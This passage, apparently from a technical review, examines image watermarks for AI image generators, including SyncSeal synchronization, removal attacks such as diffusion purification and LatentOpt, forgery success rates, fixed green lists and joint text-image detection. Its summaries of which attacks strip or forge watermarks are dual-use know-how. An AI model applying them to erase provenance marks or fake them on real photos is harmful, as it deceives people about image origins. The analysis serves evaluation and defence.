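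WAM is trained to handle arbitrary patterns, and Jovanović and colleagues suggested that a network trained specifically for synchronization would do better. In September 2025, a group at Meta that included some of the same researchers presented such a network, SyncSeal. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a separate layer that can be used with any image watermark.

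SyncSeal has two networks. The embedder adds a faint pattern to the brightness of the whole image. The extractor predicts where the four corners of the received image lay in the original. After a horizontal flip, for example, the top-left corner of the received image corresponds to the top-right corner of the original. Four such pairs of points determine a homography, a type of mapping that includes flips, rotations, crops from any part of the image and changes of perspective. The program reverses this mapping before it reads the main watermark, so it doesn't have to search through angles.

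The researchers trained both networks together to minimise the distance between the predicted corners $\hat p_i$ and the true ones $p_i$:

$$L_{\text{sync}} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert \hat p_i - p_i \rVert_1$$

A third network learned to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones, and a second loss trained the embedder to make this harder, which kept the pattern hard to see. Each training image went through three random geometric changes, which could include rotations of up to 135° in either direction, horizontal flips, perspective shifts and crops that kept at least 30% of the area. It then went through two changes to its pixel values, drawn from JPEG compression, blur, and adjustments to brightness, contrast and saturation. Training took about two days on eight V100 chips.

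Fernandez and colleagues compared SyncSeal with the quadrant method on 1,000 photographs. The first four columns give the average distance in pixels between predicted and true corners.

| Method | Flip | Rotation by 10° | Crop | Perspective | PSNR | Time to embed | Time to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrants | 1.7 | 5.5 | 55.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 dB | 69 ms | 565 ms |
| SyncSeal | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 43.9 dB | 12 ms | 12 ms |

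Fernandez and colleagues write that SyncSeal does better on all geometric transformations, but the quadrant method was more accurate on flips. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the detector found the token watermark in all flipped images with either method. The quadrant method did poorly on perspective changes mainly because it was never meant to handle them. Its poor result on crops is stronger evidence against it, because they tested it only on the top-left crops it supports. SyncSeal also changes the image less. Its PSNR corresponds to a typical difference of under 2 brightness levels out of 255, compared with more than 4 for the quadrant method.

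Replacing the quadrants with SyncSeal raised detection of the token watermark from 0.79 to 0.92 on crops, from 0.01 to 1.00 after a 30° rotation and from 0.01 to 0.95 after a strong perspective shift. The average, including unaltered and flipped images, rose from 0.56 to 0.97. Most of that gain comes from the rotation and the perspective shift, which the quadrant method does not cover.

SyncSeal may also make fewer false corrections. When the researchers altered only pixel values, the average corner error stayed below 3 pixels for each of eight alterations. These did not include noise, the worst case for the quadrants. Fernandez and colleagues also give no detection rates for the token watermark with SyncSeal after changes to pixel values, so it is unclear how much of the loss in the earlier table SyncSeal removes. Combined changes can still cause large errors. With the contrast halved, the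 corner error rose to 28 pixels for a 5° rotation and 90 pixels for a strong perspective shift.

SyncSeal also cannot recover an image's original size after someone resizes it. This doesn't matter if a generator always produces the same size, but a provider offering several sizes would have to try each one before reading the tokens.

Fernandez and colleagues also added SyncSeal to five other watermarks. For the first four in the table, the score is the share of message bits read correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. For Tree-Ring, a watermark for diffusion models, it is the detection rate at 1% false positives. All scores are averages over unaltered images and four geometric changes.

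| Watermark | Without SyncSeal | With SyncSeal |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| MBRS | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| TrustMark | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| WAM | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Losses on unaltered images were small. The largest was for MBRS, which fell from 0.98 to 0.95. The cluster-based token watermark from Lukovnikov and colleagues also fails after rotation and cropping, and they recommend SyncSeal to fix this.

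### An outside test of SyncSeal

In September 2026, Yao, Poór and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the company Garandor published *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, a benchmark of local watermarks, which hide a message in one region of an image. They tested five watermarks with and without SyncSeal on 800 images and 55 kinds of alteration. They did not test the token-level scheme, so their results are relevant to it only for what they show about SyncSeal.

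The evidence score is $-\log_{10} p$, where $p$ is the probability that random guessing would get at least as many message bits right. A score of 3 means one chance in a thousand. For MaskWM, the most robust of the five watermarks, SyncSeal raised the average score from 5.14 to 10.91 across geometric changes including rotation, cropping and perspective. The largest gain, 12.36 points, was for shearing, which slants the image. After a diagonal flip, which swaps rows and columns, the score rose from 0.48 to 12.41.

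After a vertical flip, however, the score stayed below 0.5 even with SyncSeal, probably because of the range of transformations in its training. That training included horizontal flips and quarter turns, which together make a diagonal flip. A vertical flip is a horizontal flip plus a half turn, which exceeds the training limit of 135° on a single rotation. If this explanation is right, the weakness would affect the token watermark as well. A provider could work around it by running a second test on the image turned upside down. SyncSeal also did not help when an image generator extended the picture beyond its original borders.

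SyncSeal lowered the score of PixelSeal, a recent post-hoc watermark, even on unaltered images, and slightly worsened TrustMark's results on some edits, such as crops. Yao and colleagues suggest that the added pattern interferes with the faint pixel changes that PixelSeal's decoder detects. The token watermark seems less sensitive to the added pattern, since Fernandez and colleagues still detected it in all unaltered images with SyncSeal added.

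## When someone tries to remove, hide or forge the watermark

Blur and JPEG compression happen in ordinary sharing, but an attacker deliberately chooses changes that may erase the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues tested two such changes, neural compression and diffusion purification, which reprocesses the image with a diffusion model. Both can be applied to an image without the key, the generator or its tokenizer. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for 1,000 images per model.

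| Model | Attack | Base | FT | FT+Augs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taming | Purification | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Taming | Neural compression | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Chameleon | Purification | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Chameleon | Neural compression | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| RAR-XL | Purification | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| RAR-XL | Neural compression | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The finetuning included neither change, so the researchers were surprised that it helped. Chameleon gained little because its 1,024 tokens per image were already enough for detection. The scores are for moderate attacks, and the researchers show the damage in sample images but don't measure it. They also tried stronger purification, but consider the strongest setting less relevant because it alters the image too much.

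The watermark's settings matter as much as the finetuning. On Taming with FT+Augs, doubling δ to 4 raised detection after purification from 0.70 to 0.86 but reduced image quality, as described earlier. Lengthening the context to h = 3 lowered detection to 0.24, which is worse than h = 1 without finetuning.

### Comparison with other watermarks

Jovanović and colleagues compared their scheme with four post-hoc watermarks, CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and WAM, and concluded that each either disappears after geometric changes or fails against purification and neural compression. This is clearly true of three of them. CIN and MBRS fail in both ways. WAM survives geometric changes, but purification reduced its detection rate to 0.06 on Taming and 0.26 on Chameleon.

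TrustMark is a harder case. It scored about 0.75 on geometric changes and between 0.86 and 0.99 on neural compression, so the claim depends on purification alone. There it scored 0.40 on Taming, 0.42 on RAR-XL and 0.64 on Chameleon. These are the full results for Chameleon:

| Watermark | Unaltered | Valuemetric | Geometric | Purification | Neural compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT+Augs+Sync | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
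| CIN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| MBRS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| TrustMark | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| WAM | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On Chameleon, TrustMark beats the full token scheme in every category except purification, and each method's lowest score is 0.64. The researchers count scores below 0.6 as failures, so neither method fails on this model. On the other two models, the token scheme beats TrustMark on geometric changes as well as purification.

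The researchers also object that a post-hoc watermark's p-value has no theoretical guarantee, because the neural network that reads the hidden message may make biased or correlated errors. This objection is also weakest for Chameleon, since they did not check their own test on its fixed split.

Some watermarks for diffusion models also resist purification. Like token watermarks, they change what the model draws. One of these, Gaussian Shading, scored 1.00 on both purification and neural compression in tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only 0.01 on geometric changes. Tree-Ring scored 0.81 on purification and 0.85 on neural compression.

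### Combined changes

Jovanović and colleagues concede that their scheme does not withstand a removal attack combined with a geometric change. The results for WAM help explain why, since the synchronization layer is made of WAM messages. Purification usually destroys those messages but leaves many of the tokens readable, so the detector can still find the watermark if the image has kept its orientation. If someone has also flipped the image, the detector cannot undo the flip without those messages.

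The researchers believe this combination would defeat most other current watermarks, and they leave the problem open. SyncSeal, which later replaced the quadrants, did not have purification in its training.

### The 2026 attack study

In April 2026, Andreas Müller, Denis Lukovnikov and six colleagues published a broader set of attacks in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*. They attacked 100 watermarked images for each combination of watermark and generator. They tested Jovanović and colleagues' scheme on Taming, RAR-XL and Anole (an open substitute for Chameleon), with the finetuned tokenizers but without the synchronization layer.

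The table gives average detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The PSNR column measures the damage to the FT+Augs images. At 24 decibels, pixels typically differ by about 16 brightness levels out of 255, and at 32 decibels by about 6. None of these attackers had the secret key.

| Attack | What the attacker had | FT+Augs | ClusterMark | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
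| Regeneration, one round | A public diffusion model | 0.36 | 0.85 | 24.1 dB |
| Regeneration, three rounds | A public diffusion model | 0.02 | 0.29 | 21.1 dB |
| CtrlRegen+ | A public diffusion model | 0.22 | 0.80 | 24.3 dB |
| LatentOpt | An unrelated tokenizer | 0.42 | 0.78 | 32.1 dB |
| LatentOpt | The generator's tokenizer before finetuning | 0.11 | 0.42 | 32.2 dB |
| LatentOpt | The detector's exact encoder | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.3 dB |

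One round of regeneration changes many pixels, but the result still looks much like the original. The LPIPS score, which estimates visible difference, was 0.11 after one round and 0.29 after three. LatentOpt, an attack aimed at the tokenizer, changes pixels much less.

Keeping the finetuned tokenizer weights secret gives a provider limited protection. Attacks that need only public models would still be possible, and these removed the watermark from most images. If the provider had finetuned a public tokenizer, as was the case for all three generators tested here, an attacker could start from the original version. With that version, LatentOpt left the watermark detectable in only 11% of images.

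The LatentOpt figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve without access to the detector. Müller and colleagues checked each image against the detector up to 30 times during the attack and reported the version that best evaded detection. An attacker who cannot query the detector would not know which version to keep. The regeneration results do not have this problem.

#### Why the results differ from the original tests

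Jovanović and colleagues detected 70% of Taming images and 79% of RAR-XL images after purification. Müller and colleagues detected only 6% and 36% after one round of regeneration, which implies about 66% for Anole. The two groups used different diffusion models and settings, so they tested different attacks. The geometric tests also differed. The 2026 study still detected 55% of geometrically altered images without using the synchronization layer, compared with 1% to 3% in the original tests.

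The original tests also used ten ImageNet classes, while the later study used all thousand. For RAR-XL, Müller and colleagues used the sampling settings its developers recommended instead of the defaults in the watermark's code. The recommended settings may have left less randomness for the bias to influence. With 100 images per generator, chance alone could shift a result by several percentage points, but that is far too little to explain the gap on Taming.

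The comparison with ClusterMark, which gives similar tokens the same colour, calls for more caution. Müller, Lukovnikov and Asja Fischer co-wrote the study and also created ClusterMark. Each scheme ran with its default settings, so ClusterMark again had the stronger bias, which probably accounts for some of its lead. The averages also cover different generators, because ClusterMark was tested on RAR-XL and two versions of LlamaGen.

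### Forgery

A forger tries to make the detector flag an image that the provider's model did not generate. A forged watermark could discredit an authentic photograph, or lead a developer to discard it when removing AI-generated images from a training set. Müller and colleagues gave the forger one watermarked image as a reference and 100 ordinary photographs to alter.

The detector for Jovanović and colleagues' scheme flagged 6% of the altered photographs when the forger had an unrelated tokenizer, 10% with the original tokenizer and 15% with the detector's exact encoder. PSNR was about 32 decibels in each case. Even these low rates may be overstated, because the researchers again reported the best result from up to 30 checks. On Anole, forgers without its tokenizer never succeeded.

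ClusterMark was about as hard to forge without the detector's encoder, but the success rate rose to 79% when the attacker had it. Müller and colleagues suggest that LlamaGen's codebook is responsible, because its vectors have only 8 dimensions, compared with 256 in the other token-based models. Having fewer dimensions makes it easier to steer an image towards chosen tokens.

BitMark, by contrast, was hard to remove and easy to forge. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues designed it in 2025 for Infinity, a generator that predicts individual bits at increasing resolutions. Infinity's images are larger and contain far more bits than the other generators' images have tokens, so the statistical test is much stronger. Every BitMark image remained detectable after each regeneration attack in the table. Only an attacker with both the exact encoder and the list of favoured bit patterns could remove the watermark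 completely, at a PSNR of 46 decibels.

However, a forger using an unrelated tokenizer succeeded on 88% of photographs, at about 32 decibels. Another attack required no model or reference image and gave ordinary photographs a median p-value of about $3 \cdot 10^{-7}$ at 37.5 decibels. Raising the detection threshold does not solve the problem, because some forged images score as high as genuine ones do after a removal attack.

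### Is a fixed green list safe?

Researchers have reverse-engineered fixed green lists (h = 0) for text, but Jovanović and colleagues still used one for Chameleon's images. They argue that an outsider can easily split text into tokens but cannot do the same for an image if the provider hides the tokenizer. Image tokenizers also have more degrees of freedom than text tokenizers, which should make them harder to imitate. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

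Yilmaz, Petrova and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniMark* that a fixed list fails completely once an attacker discovers it. They propose using the key and the position number to derive a different partition for each position in the token sequence. In their forgery test, an attacker who knew half of the partition succeeded 68% of the time against IndexMark, which uses a fixed list, and less than 2% of the time against UniMark.

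The test assumes that the attacker already knows part of the list, so it does not settle the dispute with Jovanović and colleagues over whether an attacker could learn it. The result for UniMark is also hard to reconcile with its own detection rule. Half of the tokens are green by chance, so an unmarked image with 256 tokens has about 128 green ones, and 147 are enough to pass at a 1% threshold. A forger who knew the split at half the positions could aim for 128 green tokens there and expect another 64 by chance, for a total of 192. Many of the chosen tokens could change when the image is re-read and it would still pass. UniMark also uses the same splits for every image marked with the same key, so it replaces one fixed list with 256 fixed lists.

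There are other reasons to treat UniMark's measurements cautiously. Yilmaz and colleagues report that the watermark of Jovanović and colleagues survived random crops to 75% of the area in 82.6% of images. In the original tests, the watermark survived cropping in almost no images without the synchronization layer, and the quadrants cannot handle crops that remove all four corners.

The objection to a fixed list still applies to a provider that builds on a public tokenizer, because the argument for such a list depends on keeping the tokenizer secret. The 2026 forgery results do not resolve the objection either, because each forger had a single watermarked image and did not try to reconstruct a list from many.

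### When users run the model themselves

The red-green bias is part of the sampling program, so a user who has the weights can avoid the watermark by running an ordinary sampler. Finetuning the decoder does not change this, because it only makes the tokens easier to recover.

Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, address this with DistSeal, which puts a watermark into the model's weights. They train one network to hide a 64-bit message in an image's vectors and another to read it from the finished image. They then apply the first network to training images, convert the altered vectors into tokens, and continue training the transformer on these sequences so that it learns to generate watermarked ones with ordinary sampling. For RAR-XL, this took 50 GPU-hours. Alternatively, they train the decoder to add the watermark.

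| RAR-XL version | Bits read correctly, unaltered | Bits read correctly, average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the transformer | 94.9% | 89.1% | 3.32 |
| Watermark in the decoder | 99.1% | 90.6% | 3.62 |

The average covers unaltered images and images altered by pixel-value changes, geometric changes, compression, or a combination of JPEG compression, cropping and darkening. For the combination alone, accuracy was 77% for the transformer and 70% for the decoder.

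A watermark in the decoder disappears if the user switches to another compatible decoder, and one in the transformer fades with further training. Rebuffi and colleagues finetuned the watermarked RAR-XL transformer on 50 unmarked images of one class, as a user adapting the model might. Bit accuracy fell to 76% with a low learning rate and 65% with a higher one. At 65%, the average image has about 42 of 64 bits right, which would only just pass a 1% false-positive threshold even if the bits read from unmarked images behaved like fair coin tosses. DistSeal also lacks the red-green scheme's theoretical p-value because it reads its message with a neural network.

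A provider could use both watermarks. Adding the red-green bias with δ = 2 to the watermarked transformer reduced DistSeal's average bit accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. The test did not measure the green count, so it does not show how well the red-green watermark works alongside DistSeal.

### Hiding generated text next to an image

Someone who publishes a generated article with an illustration may paraphrase the text to hide its origin. Joint detection counters this by counting the green tokens in the text and image together. Jovanović and colleagues tested it by prompting Chameleon to explain and illustrate different subjects. Joint detection still worked when they randomly changed up to 60% of the text tokens, as long as the image was intact.

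The image supplies most of the tokens in the joint count, with 1,024 against an average of only about 227 for the texts. Counting them together helps even if the image's signal is somewhat weaker than the text's. For example, if 28% of a text's 256 tokens and 26% of an image's 1,024 tokens are green, where chance would give 25%, the p-value is about 0.14 for the text, 0.25 for the image and 0.13 for both together.

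The same imbalance makes a badly damaged image harmful to joint detection. Suppose 84 of 227 text tokens are green, which gives a p-value of about 0.00004. Adding an image with the 256 green tokens expected by chance raises the p-value to about 0.04, so the article no longer passes a 1% threshold. In the experiment, moderate noise in the image did little harm. At somewhat higher noise levels, joint detection helped only once enough of the text had changed.

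Jovanović and colleagues argue that separate watermarks could not offer the same benefit, because a sound test would have to use the larger of the two p-values. This is correct if the goal is to show that the text and the image both carry the watermark, but their stated aim is to show that the article came from the model. The joint count itself cannot establish that both parts came from the model, because a strongly marked image can push the count over the threshold even when the text is unmarked.

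For the weaker claim that at least one part carries the watermark, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, is also sound. It multiplies the two p-values to get P and calculates the combined p-value as

$$p = P\,(1 - \ln P)$$

In the example with two weak signals, Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.15, slightly worse than the joint count's 0.13. In the example with the ruined image, it gives about 0.0002, and the article passes easily. Fisher's method also allows different values of γ for text and images, which the joint count does not.
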